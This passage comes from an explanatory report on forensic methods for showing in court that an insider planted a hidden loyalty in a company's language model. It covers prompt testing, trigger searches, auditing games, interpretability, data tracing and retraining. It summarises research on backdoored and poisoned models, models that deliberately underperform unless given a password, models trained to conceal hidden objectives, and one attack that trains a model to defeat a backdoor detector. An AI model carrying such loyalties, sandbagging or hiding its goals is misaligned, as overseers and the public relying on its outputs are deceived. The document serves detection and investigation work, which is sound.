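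The defence should then receive the prompts, the settings, the grading code and every raw answer, including those that do not fit the claim. Ilves's lawyers can rerun the test on the custodian's copy and add their own bids. If the preference disappears on those bids, the prosecutor's finding applies less widely than it first appeared to.

### How many prompts are enough

Suppose first that the model has a backdoor that makes it put Reeve's firm at the top when a request contains a certain phrase. The experts run 50 requests with the phrase and 50 without it. The firm comes first in 46 of the requests with the phrase and 1 of those without, a difference a jury would hardly need statistics to see. If the phrase made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a billion billion tests. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, which are ranges of true rates that fit the data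 reasonably well, run from about 81 to 97 per cent with the phrase and from about 0.4 to 11 per cent without it.

A subtle loyalty is much harder to demonstrate. Suppose a bid comes first 50 per cent of the time under another firm's name and 58 per cent under the name of Reeve's firm. With 50 requests in each group, the typical result would be 25 against 29, and a gap at least that large would appear nearly half the time even if the name had no effect.

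Statisticians choose the number of prompts by fixing two error rates. Testing at the 5 per cent level means accepting a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. A power of 80 per cent means having an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the prompts needed in each group:

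(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.58 × 0.42) ÷ (0.58 − 0.50)² ≈ 605

The number rises quickly as the effect shrinks, because halving the difference roughly quadruples it.

| Rate under another name | Rate under Reeve's firm's name | Prompts needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | about 90 |
| 50% | 58% | about 600 |
| 50% | 54% | about 2,400 |
| 50% | 52% | about 9,800 |

Even with 600 prompts in each group, one test in five would miss a real eight-point shift, so a single negative result from the defence's expert would not rule one out. The prompts also have to differ from one another, because running six bids a hundred times each would measure precisely how the model treats those six bids but reveal little about how it treats others.

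The experts need fewer prompts if they run each bid under both names, compare the two results, and count only the pairs in which changing the name changed the result. Suppose Reeve's firm's name moves a bid into first place in 14 per cent of pairs and out of it in 6 per cent. The difference is still eight points, but about 240 pairs are enough. McNemar's test is the usual method for such pairs. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used it in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* to check models that deliberately did badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password. They required each model to score at least ten points higher with the password, with the gain significant at the 5 per cent level on 100 questions.

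### Searching for an unknown trigger

Sometimes investigators suspect a backdoor but do not know its trigger. They might try 1,000 candidate phrases from Ilves's messages and code, and flag any that changes the rankings at the 1 per cent level. A harmless phrase passes such a test one time in a hundred, so the search produces about ten false hits even if none of the phrases does anything:

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

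If one of the phrases is the real trigger, the search returns about eleven hits, and ten of them are false. An expert who showed jurors one of those ten and mentioned only the 1 per cent level would badly mislead them.

The experts should therefore test all eleven again on fresh prompts. Each of the ten false hits passed by luck and has only a 1 per cent chance of passing again, so on average about 0.1 of them will survive. A trigger that works in 46 of 50 requests will pass easily. Repeating the test on the old prompts would not help, because the false hits already happened to do well on them. For the same reason, the bid that first made the buyer suspicious should not count towards the final result. The experts should also tell the court how many candidates the search covered.

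Investigators may not need the exact trigger phrase to set off a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that parts of a trigger often work, and that in some models a single token (a word or part of one) is enough. This makes a trigger easier to find, but the phrase that works in the test may differ from the one that somebody trained into the model. An expert can testify that a phrase sets off the behaviour without claiming that Ilves chose it.

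### What auditors find by talking to a model

Researchers measure how well auditors discover hidden behaviours by running auditing games, in which one team trains a behaviour into a model and another team looks for it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game on a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how its trainers scored it, and to conceal this. Three of four teams found the hidden objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Lamerton and Roger note that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, while tools that examine its activations could recover the objective.

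Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, made the game harder by including harmless models. One team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were harmless, but the team could give any model distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors had 160 person-hours and relied mostly on prompts and transcripts, though they could also examine activations. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they got two of the five right.

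The false accusations should worry a prosecutor more than the miss. The auditors mistook odd behaviour for the behaviour they were looking for, which is easy to do without a matched control. But one team and five models are too few to calculate a reliable error rate.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor, which let them repeat each audit 16 times. They tested 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Most of the models rarely disclosed theirs. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each audit, which counted as a success if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time using only ordinary conversation, and 58 per cent with the best tool, in which a helper model wrote large batches of text for the audited model to continue. That tool requires more control over the input than a chat window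 gives. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since a prosecutor cannot offer a jury ten theories. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from October 2025, and a stronger one would probably do better.

One of the 14 behaviours was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely revealed it. When another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. Larkfield's experts could have their model write procurement requests in the same way and count how often Reeve's firm appears in them.

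Lamerton and Roger's narrow loyalties were harder to find. The researchers tried five ways of questioning each model, with 30 answers for each method, and varied how much the questioner knew. The politician's name seems to be the most useful clue. Questioners who knew only that a loyalty might exist detected nothing, and neither did those who also knew the condition that activated it. Once they knew the name, the most successful method detected the loyalty in 17 per cent of answers from one model, though several other methods found nothing. When the questioner knew both the name and the condition, the detection rate was 18 per cent for the right politician and between 4 and 8 per cent for four others.

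### What access to weights or training data adds

Lamerton and Roger had much more success with the training data. They asked a language model to rate how concerning 100 random training conversations were. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3 per cent was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. The numbers are small, but a person could read the flagged conversations in a few minutes. The poisoned examples were fairly conspicuous, though, because they encouraged violence and other extreme acts. Examples that merely praise a delivery firm would look much more ordinary. Finding suspicious examples also does not show that they caused the behaviour. Showing that requires data tracing.

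If the experts have the weights, they can search for a backdoor without guessing phrases. Microsoft's scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that installed a backdoor. It gets the model to repeat fragments of those examples, then ranks possible triggers by their effect on the model's attention (the mechanism that determines which parts of the input influence the next word) and on the randomness of its output. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is encouraging, but a tool that wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a one in twenty chance of raising no false alarms on 13. Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so it may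 work less well against a loyalty.

Khilar's method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the original model and a few harmless variants, without running the suspect model, and looks for a token to which the weights have become unusually sensitive. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". The method found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, but these were in models roughly a thousandth of the size assumed for Larkfield's. Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the method can train the model to defeat it while the backdoor still works every time.

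A third approach needs no guess about the trigger and can detect less rigid behaviours. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a clean model to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model does not learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models diverge when a prompt comes close to it. They ranked 518 groups of test prompts by this divergence and scored how well the ten highest groups matched the hidden behaviour, from 0 to 1. A random order would have scored about 0.02 or less. A backdoor that responded to obsessive Harry Potter fans scored 0.74. A political slant, which is closer to a loyalty, scored 0.32. It appeared only when users claimed a federal affiliation and asked for a policy position.

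A defence lawyer could reasonably question how the test prompts in that experiment were chosen. An AI model wrote them without being told that any backdoor existed, but the researchers specified a few of the groups themselves and chose subjects close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include such subjects. An expert who used the method on Larkfield's model would need to show that the prompts about delivery firms were chosen in some neutral way.

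Access to the weights does not always help. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, tools that examine or alter activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker concealment training. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and slightly reduced success on models with stronger concealment training. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 models from an earlier project, a tool that translates activations into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general abilities. A published success rate therefore depends partly on how the researchers built their test models, and an expert should not present it as the tool's accuracy on Larkfield's. Failure to find a hidden behaviour also does not prove that a model has none.

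### What interpretability adds

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model between the prompt and the answer. Their work could strengthen a behavioural finding by showing which internal signal produces the behaviour. Their experiments also show how an expert could misread such a signal.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with a harmless backdoor, in which a three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that responded to the Latin phrase but not to ordinary translation requests or random text. Without the translation requests for comparison, they might have picked a feature that just represents French.

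Antoun and colleagues then tested whether each feature affected the behaviour. In the best French example, removing the selected features reduced the rate of French answers to triggered prompts from 82 to 3 per cent. Adding one feature to clean prompts made the model switch to French 89 per cent of the time. Another feature, from a different part of the model, identified triggered prompts perfectly, but adding or removing it had almost no effect. They call a feature a detector if it only recognises the trigger, and a causal handle if changing it changes the behaviour.

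The same distinction would matter at Larkfield. Any model that reads bids must represent the bidders' names, so a feature that responds to Reeve's firm proves nothing. The expert would have to remove the feature and show that the firm falls to the position its price and record deserve, while other firms' rankings stay the same. Removing a rival firm's feature would be a sensible control. This evidence may still be incomplete, because in the experiments on the switch to German, removing features could stop the switch entirely but adding them almost never caused it.

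Antoun and colleagues also tried to approximate an investigation in which the trigger is unknown, by training the autoencoders on text that did not contain it. Some features could still switch clean prompts into French or German more than 90 per cent of the time. But passing the activations through those autoencoders suppressed most of the backdoor before the researchers had removed anything, so they could not test whether the features carried the trigger's effect. They also scored the features using triggered prompts, which a real investigator would not have. Interpretability seems more useful for explaining a behaviour that ordinary tests have already found than for finding an unknown one.

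An expert is also unlikely to find a separate malicious component to show the jury. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the real Latin phrases with ten fake ones for each language, matched in length, to find the parts of the model that responded only to the real trigger. Many of the most important parts were also ones the model uses to choose its output language in normal text. If loyalties work in a similar way, a preference for Reeve's firm would depend on the parts of the model that judge every supplier. It might look much the same inside the model whether Ilves planted it or the model learned it from years of good press.

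## Tracing the behaviour to a training run and its data

Larkfield's experts can often separate these two explanations by checking when the preference first appeared. If years of good press produced it, the model should already show it at the end of pre-training. If the procurement batch produced it, the model should show no preference for Reeve's firm at the checkpoint just before that run, but should favour it at the checkpoint just after. The experts would test those two checkpoints first, with the same prompts and grading as in their behavioural test.

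### Searching the checkpoints

Sometimes investigators have no particular run in mind. Suppose Larkfield kept 1,024 checkpoints, spaced evenly from the start of training to release. The last one favours Reeve's firm, and the untrained model could not have. The experts test the middle checkpoint. If it shows the preference, they search the first half of training, and otherwise the second half. Each test halves the number of possible intervals, so ten tests leave one:

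1,024 ÷ 2¹⁰ = 1

The preference then appeared between two neighbouring checkpoints, and the experts can use the training log to list the examples the model was trained on between those checkpoints.

A single wrong test result sends the search into the wrong half. If each test is right 95 per cent of the time, all ten are right only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). That rises to about 95 per cent if each test is right 99.5 per cent of the time. So the experts should use more prompts for each test than seems necessary, and finish by testing a few checkpoints on either side of the interval.

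The search also assumes that the behaviour persists once the model has learned it, which is not always true. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 small language models from scratch, in sets that were identical except for one row of data. At step 200 of 9,536, they inserted a short passage into that row. Fifty steps later, models that had seen a passage predicted it measurably better than models that had not. By the end of training, the difference was no longer detectable. An insider would presumably use far more than one row, but a later training run could still suppress a preference, and another could revive it. Halving would then find one point where the preference appeared, but perhaps not the first. Testing every 32nd checkpoint first, to see whether the preference rises only once, is safer. That takes 32 tests, plus five more to search the interval where it rose.

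Behaviours can also emerge gradually. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on web text and arithmetic, then tested it on 200 problems that required combining operations in an order it had never seen. It solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of them at four successive checkpoints. A search for the point where the model first solves more than half would identify the interval between the last two checkpoints, but much of the learning had already happened by then. If a preference grows this way, the experts should plot its size at many checkpoints and report a range of steps instead of a single interval. They should also measure the probability that the model assigns to ranking Reeve's firm first, because it can start to change well before the rankings do.

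Finding the interval does not rule out a contribution from earlier training. Lee and colleagues gave two models the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The one previously trained on computer code later solved 130 of the 200 problems, and the one trained on web text solved 26. Ilves could similarly argue that the press coverage had prepared the model and that his batch only triggered the behaviour. The experts would have to test that argument by retraining the model on altered data.

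### How data tracing works

The interval might contain a few hundred thousand examples, which is too many to read. Data tracing ranks them by their estimated effect on a chosen output.

An expert starts with the output to explain, such as a ranking that put Reeve's firm above a cheaper rival. The loss measures how badly the model predicts that output, so a lower loss means the model is more likely to produce it. The expert computes the gradient of the loss, a list of how much the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly, and then does the same for a training example. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the example also makes the output more likely.

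TracIn, a method from 2020, turns this into a score by adding up the similarity at several checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z_test) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z_test, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

Here z is the training example, z_test is the output under study, and θₜ is the weights at checkpoint t. L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in one step. The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) explain in *f-INE* that a single step of training on z moves the weights against z's gradient, which lowers the loss on z_test by roughly the learning rate times this dot product.

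The influence function is older and adds a correction. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, give it as:

IF(z, z_test) = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z_test, θ̂) · ∇L(z, θ̂)

θ̂ stands for the finished weights. H, the Hessian, is a table of how quickly each entry in the gradient changes as each weight changes, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The correction gives less importance to weights that the rest of the training data already holds firmly in place. A negative score means that giving z more weight in training would lower the loss on z_test, and so push the model towards that output.

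Suppose a model has only two weights. The gradient for the suspicious ranking is (2, −1), the learning rate is 0.01, and H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Dividing the gradient's entries by 4 and 1 gives (0.5, −1).

| Training example | Its gradient | TracIn score, one checkpoint | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: praises Reeve's firm | (3, −2) | 0.01 × (6 + 2) = 0.08 | −(1.5 + 2) = −3.5 |
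| B: praises a rival | (−1, 1) | 0.01 × (−2 − 1) = −0.03 | −(−0.5 − 1) = +1.5 |
| C: explains a tax form | (1, 2) | 0.01 × (2 − 2) = 0 | −(0.5 − 2) = +1.5 |

Both methods identify example A as pushing the model towards the suspicious ranking. They disagree about C, which has no effect according to TracIn and as much effect as B according to the influence function. An expert who used only one of them might not notice that the answer depended on the method.

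### Why the older methods are weak evidence

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers applied them to neural networks in 2017. Influence functions are hard to scale because the Hessian of a model with 400 billion weights would have 1.6 × 10²³ entries, so every practical version relies on an approximation. TracIn avoids the Hessian, and LESS (2024) adapts TracIn's approach to language models by compressing the gradients and comparing only their directions.

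All of these methods estimate the effect of removing an example and training again, but the estimates can be unstable. Panda and colleagues trained a small image classifier twice, changing only the order of two examples. One of them received a high score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. A defence lawyer could therefore ask why the example that looks most incriminating no longer does when the training order changes.

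Panda and colleagues' own method uses how an example's scores vary during training, not just their average. They added 50 instructions slanted against Joe Biden to an instruction dataset and trained Llama-3.1-8B on it. The top fifth of their ranking contained more than 60 per cent of the slanted instructions, compared with 44 per cent for LESS and 20 per cent for a random ranking. Even with this improvement, investigators would have to read a fifth of the data and would miss more than a third of the slanted instructions.

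The choice of method also matters. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. Methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients or shared words, gave moderately similar results. Agreement between different kinds was low and depended on the task. The experts have a dozen methods to choose from, so they should name theirs in the written protocol before they run it, as they did with the behavioural test.

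Newer work has made the estimates far more accurate over short stretches of training. *MAGIC* (2025) works backwards through every update in a run to calculate how each example affected the result, and predicts the effect of changing the data almost exactly. This takes a lot of computation because, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), it needs a separate backward pass through the whole run for each output under study. When Lee and colleagues tried it on a full run of a small model, the numbers grew too large for the computer to represent. After they limited that growth, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with actual retraining, barely better than chance. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was 0.86 or higher. A simple comparison of gradients at a single checkpoint scored close to zero.

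These results are a good reason to search the checkpoints before tracing any data. They also limit what an expert can say about individual rows. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed (the starting number for a run's random choices), the batch size or the optimizer, the ranking of individual blocks of text changed almost completely, but the pattern for whole categories of data stayed much the same. An expert can therefore say with more confidence that the procurement batch affected the rankings than that row 4,117 did.

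### Recent tests on planted examples

The most impressive scores come from methods that do not compare gradients of the weights. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, October 2025) introduced representation gradient tracing, or RepT. For each example, RepT takes the model's activations at the end of the prompt and the direction in which they would have to change to produce the start of the response. It joins the two into one list of numbers, then ranks the training examples by how closely their lists match that of the suspicious output.

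Li and colleagues tested RepT on three open models with seven or eight billion weights. For the backdoor test, they took 5,000 clean examples and poisoned 5 per cent of them, adding the trigger "TY" to the prompt and an insult to the response. The trained models responded with the insult to more than 99 per cent of prompts containing the trigger. In a separate test, 250 of 5,000 examples showed an assistant complying with harmful requests. They compared RepT with six older methods, including influence functions, TracIn and LESS. The table gives the share of planted examples among the 100 that each method ranked highest. Random guessing would score 5 per cent.

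| Model | Backdoor: RepT | Backdoor: best older method | Harmful data: RepT | Harmful data: best older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.9% | 8.5% | 99.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 9.8% | 98.4% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 5.1% | 100% | 45.3% |

The older methods did better on false facts. When 100 of 1,000 examples gave sodium as the answer instead of silver, almost all of the ten examples that influence functions ranked highest for Qwen were planted. Their accuracy fell further down the list, while RepT's stayed above 90 per cent through the first 100. RepT was also much faster than LESS, taking 26 minutes rather than 140 hours for a seven-billion-weight model with all its weights trained.

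But the backdoor test was easy for any method that looks for resemblance, because every poisoned prompt began with "TY" and a text search would have found them all. Li and colleagues also scored the methods by how many planted examples they found, and did not retrain the models without those examples. They acknowledge that they have not tested biases that build up from many small influences, and a preference for a delivery firm could easily be one of these.

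Gao, Quan and colleagues tackle a harder search problem in *Beware What You Autocomplete* (July 2026). Their system, CodeTracer, looks for the poisoned files that taught a code-writing model to suggest insecure code. In most tests, they trained CodeGen, an open model from Salesforce, on 20 poisoned files hidden among 80,000 clean ones. They used eight kinds of attack and three kinds of insecure code, including web requests that don't check a site's identity.

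CodeTracer works in three steps. A language model (GPT-4.1 by default) reads the bad suggestion and writes a structured description of what makes it unsafe. A search tool then finds the 500 training files with the most similar code. Finally, the language model checks whether each file does the same unsafe thing. A search costs about 33 cents and takes 47 seconds.

CodeTracer missed at most 3 per cent of the poisoned files, while ten other tracing methods missed between 17 and 100 per cent. It still worked when Gao and colleagues hid the same number of poisoned files among eight million clean ones, and it missed 5 per cent when an attacker padded the malicious code with irrelevant material to mislead the search. Removing the files that CodeTracer flagged cut the attacks' success rate from between 17 and 89 per cent to at most 3 per cent.

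Gao and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.00, which is correct to two decimal places, but each test wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 clean files. In the tests with 20 poisoned files, more than half of the flagged files were clean. If each clean file had a different contributor, CodeTracer would have implicated more innocent people than guilty ones in those tests.

CodeTracer compares a reported output with the training files without examining the model, so it would return similar-looking files even if the model had learned the behaviour elsewhere or somebody had invented the output. Gao and colleagues recognise that false reports could distort its results and recommend that a person review the reports. At Larkfield, the experts should reproduce the suspicious ranking on the preserved checkpoint before they start tracing.

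### How far this is from a frontier model

Larkfield's post-training data might contain two million conversations, and its pre-training data trillions of words. Suppose 500 of the conversations, or 0.025 per cent, are poisoned. A tool that wrongly flags one in every 2,000 clean conversations would flag about 1,000 of them. Even if it also found every poisoned conversation, its false flags would outnumber its correct ones two to one. The planted behaviour may also survive when poisoned examples make up a small share of the data. Lamerton and Roger found that the secret loyalties they trained into models persisted when they diluted the poisoned examples to about 3 per cent of the data, the lowest share they tried.

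Companies also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and a scoring program rewards some of them. The suspect data therefore does not exist before the run starts. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used this method to plant a behaviour in a model with 1.5 billion weights. The scoring program gave a bonus to some responses that contained the nonsense word "QZXBT", and the model learned to produce that word when a prompt contained another nonsense word.

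The gradient methods scored more than four times better than chance at finding the rewarded responses, but ranking the training steps by gradient size alone, without reference to the behaviour, did about as well. The methods had found the steps at which the model was learning something. Among those steps, they could not pick out the right responses better than chance. When Nautiyal scored individual responses, the results changed from one run to the next, and even between two samples from the same model.

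Nautiyal could not score the original responses because the training logs had kept only their hashes, and had to generate similar ones from a saved checkpoint. A company that wants to be able to investigate its own reinforcement learning should keep the full text of each response and the reward it received.

### Repeating the run without the suspect data

Data tracing identifies training data that may have caused the model to favour Reeve's firm. The most direct way to check is to repeat the training without that data. If the new model treats Reeve's firm like any other, the data caused the preference.

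The experts load the last checkpoint from before the suspicious examples, along with its optimizer state, and repeat the training from there. They keep the original code, settings and data order but replace the suspicious examples. Then they run the behavioural test from their protocol on the retrained model. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of a whole training stage in the same way, as the final model's behaviour minus the behaviour it would have had without that stage's updates. If Reeve's firm gains eight percentage points from its name in the released model and none in the retrained one, the effect of the suspicious examples is eight points.

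The experts' choice of replacement for the suspicious examples matters. If they only delete the procurement batch, the model may get worse at comparing bids, and the preference could disappear for that reason. Deleting data also changes the proportions of what remains. When Lee and colleagues removed web text from a mixture, the share of arithmetic rose from 50 to 57 per cent, so they could not tell what had improved the scores. At Larkfield, a better replacement would be the same conversations with other firms' names in place of Reeve's, and no firm praised more than the rest. That would leave the procurement training intact and remove only the alleged favouritism.

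Two control runs make the result much harder to challenge. In the first, the experts repeat the run with the suspicious data left in. If the preference does not return, their reconstruction is missing something, and the preference's absence from the run without that data means little. In the second, they remove the same number of randomly chosen examples instead. Nautiyal made this second comparison in an earlier version of the experiment, using three random seeds. Removing the rewarded responses cut the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing the same number of other responses made no difference with any seed. Retraining therefore gave consistent results in a setting where the gradient scores did not.

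The model in the first of those runs still produced the nonsense word in about 65 per cent of tests after the removal, because Nautiyal had taught it the association in a short warm-up. A similar result at Larkfield would suggest that Ilves's batch strengthened a preference the model already had.

### Randomness between runs

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that training on the same data can produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the data involve chance. If the preference doesn't appear in one repeated run, that could therefore be luck.

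The ideal comparison removes chance. Speck and Shepard's models had identical weights until the step at which one row of training data differed, and the researchers confirmed this with SHA-256 hashes on two machines. Any later difference had to come from that row. Larkfield probably could not keep weights identical in runs on thousands of chips, because small variations in the order of calculations change the weights slightly.

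An inexact repeat of the training run may be good enough. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the open model OLMo 2, measured the effect of inserting documents into the training data. It compared the altered model with an exact counterfactual and with a run that used the same recipe and data as that counterfactual but in a different random order. Both comparisons gave the same estimated effect, though a reliable test needed 14 pairs of documents with the reordered run and 13 with the exact counterfactual.

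If exact repetition is impossible, the experts should do several runs with the original batch and several with the neutral one. Suppose they do three of each, and every original run shows a stronger preference than any neutral run. If the batch made no difference, that would happen by chance one time in 20. With five runs of each, the same result would happen one time in 252. Each run should use a different random seed, because the experts would learn little about the role of chance from nearly identical repeats.

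### What it costs

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Suppose the procurement run trained Larkfield's 400-billion-weight model on 500 million tokens, using chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second and cost $3 an hour.

6 × 400 billion × 500 million = 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, or about 830 chip-hours and $2,500

Ten such runs would cost $25,000, less than many expert witnesses charge. But the city used the released model, which had eleven more weeks of training. Repeating those later stages as well would show whether they would have produced the preference anyway. If they used five billion tokens, each complete repeat would cost about $27,500, and ten would cost $275,000. A company or a prosecutor could probably justify that in a serious case. Repeating pre-training on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $75 million each time, so nobody is likely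 to do it for a trial.

To test suspicious pre-training data, experts would have to use a substitute for repeating the full run, such as training a much smaller model on the same mixture. A model with one per cent of the weights needs about one per cent of the compute to train on the same data. If it developed the preference, that would support the claim that the data can cause it, but a larger model might respond differently. Experts could also repeat a short stretch of the original run and see whether the preference starts to grow.

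Zhang and colleagues also offer a way to estimate the effect of removing a training stage without retraining. They tested it on image classification and detecting toxic text, and their formulas assume a simpler optimizer than companies usually use for large language models. The estimate could help investigators decide which run to repeat first, but an expert should not present it as a substitute for repeating the run.

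### Why retraining is better evidence of causation

A similarity score measures how alike a training example and the suspicious output are, or how alike their gradients are, so an innocent example can easily score highly. RepT or CodeTracer would give a high score to a conversation that praises Reeve's firm for an award it really won, even if the model would have behaved the same without it. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and repeating the run without the batch tests nearly the same thing. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for data-tracing methods, also uses retraining to check causation. It removes the ten highest-ranked examples for each false fact, trains again and measures how often the model still repeats the falsehood.

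Retraining can still give a misleading answer when there is more than one cause. Suppose two batches praise Reeve's firm, and either would be enough to cause the preference. Removing each in turn would leave the preference in place, which would seem to clear both. If the experts suspect this, they should remove both, then put each back separately. Testing all four combinations five times each would take twenty runs and cost about $50,000 for the procurement run alone.

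Nor can the comparison show whether Ilves knew what was in the batch.

### From data rows to a job number

Suppose the retraining shows that 800 conversations caused the preference. The prosecutor must then connect those conversations to an event at Larkfield. The experts follow the company's records from the conversations to the training job that used them, checking each connection separately.

| Connection | What the experts compare | What could break it |
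|---|---|---|
| Rows to file | The row identifiers in the training log and the rows in the stored file | The log gives only file names, and the same rows appear in several files |
| File to version | The file's hash and the storage system's history | Somebody overwrote the file and the system kept no earlier version |
| Version to code change | The saved code change that added this version to the run's list of data | Somebody typed the file's location by hand when starting the job |
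| Code change to job | The code version and settings in the job's launch record | The job ran code that nobody had saved |
| Job to checkpoint | The job number stored with the checkpoint | Somebody renamed the checkpoint or copied in another one |

The file's history may show that all 800 conversations were added between an early version and the next. Investigators can then focus on the period between those versions and look for the edits on people's laptops. The job number leads them to a launch record and an account, but they must separately establish who was using the account.

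Simple arithmetic can reveal a faulty training record. Each of Nautiyal's runs should have produced 16,000 responses (1,000 steps × 4 prompts per step × 4 responses per prompt). Checking these totals, and whether each run had started fresh, revealed that one run had resumed from an earlier, interrupted attempt and mixed the two runs' checkpoints. A basic check that the model had trained had missed this. A similar mix-up could lead a court to attribute one engineer's run to another.

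The experts can also test whether the records are accurate by training from a saved checkpoint on the data that the log lists for the next few hundred steps, then comparing the result with the next saved checkpoint. They should first run the same steps twice and measure how much the results differ, so that they know what counts as a close match. A close match would be good evidence that the logged data and settings produced the later checkpoint, though not cryptographic proof of how the model was trained.

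### If somebody edited the weights, or the data is gone

An insider could change the weights directly, or train a copy elsewhere and swap it in. Data tracing would then rank thousands of innocent examples, and those at the top could be mistaken for the cause. Rerunning the training between two checkpoints is the best protection against this mistake. If the logged data produces a model without the preference every time, but the saved checkpoint has it, something happened that the log does not record.

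The experts can then compare the weights from before and after. Ordinary training usually moves most weights a little, so a large change confined to a few layers would be suspicious. They could restore the old values in those layers and test the model again, much as an expert could with the old parameters in the Two Sigma case. If the preference disappears and the model otherwise works normally, they have shown that the changes to those layers caused it, without any retraining. This is less likely to work if the insider trained a copy elsewhere, because that training would spread the changes through the whole model. Investigators would instead look for the swap in the storage logs and for the missing data on other machines.

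If Larkfield deleted the batch but kept the checkpoints, the experts can still show that the preference appeared during the procurement run. They can also repeat the later stages from the checkpoint before that run, leaving the run out. If the preference does not appear, that would support a claim that the run caused it. The result would not show which examples were responsible, or whether Ilves's batch contained any praise for Reeve's firm.

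Investigators may recover some of the data from a supplier, a backup or an AI assistant's history. The model may also repeat memorised fragments of it, as the models did for Microsoft's backdoor scanner. If Larkfield kept the hash of the deleted file, investigators could use it to identify an exact copy on somebody's laptop. The experts could then repeat the training run with that copy and see whether the preference returns.

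## Ruling out accident, outside poisoning and other causes

If the experts can show through retraining that the procurement batch made the model favour Reeve's firm, Ilves's lawyers can accept this and still deny that anyone at Larkfield intended it. The batch might have had an effect nobody foresaw, or somebody outside the company might have written the harmful part.

In a criminal trial, the defence only has to leave the jury with a reasonable doubt, and recent research gives it many ways to do so. The prosecutor cannot exclude every conceivable cause, but should test those that fit the facts before the defence raises them.

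| Explanation | What the experts should find if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect of narrow training | Odd behaviour in many areas, with no single beneficiary | Only Reeve's firm gains |
| Lopsided examples | Reeve's firm wins in the examples because its bids are better | It wins with worse bids |
| Preference inherited from another model | The model that wrote the batch also favours the firm | That model is neutral unless somebody instructs it otherwise |
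| Flawed reward | Other firms that share some feature with Reeve's also gain | The scoring code singles out Reeve's firm |
| Skewed web text | The preference predates the run, and other companies' models share it | The checkpoint before the run is neutral |
| Poisoning by an outsider or supplier | The suspicious examples were in the data when it arrived | Somebody added them after it arrived |
| AI agent acting without instruction | The agent's log shows that it chose the firm itself | A person's request named the firm |

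### Side effects of narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting results, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance.

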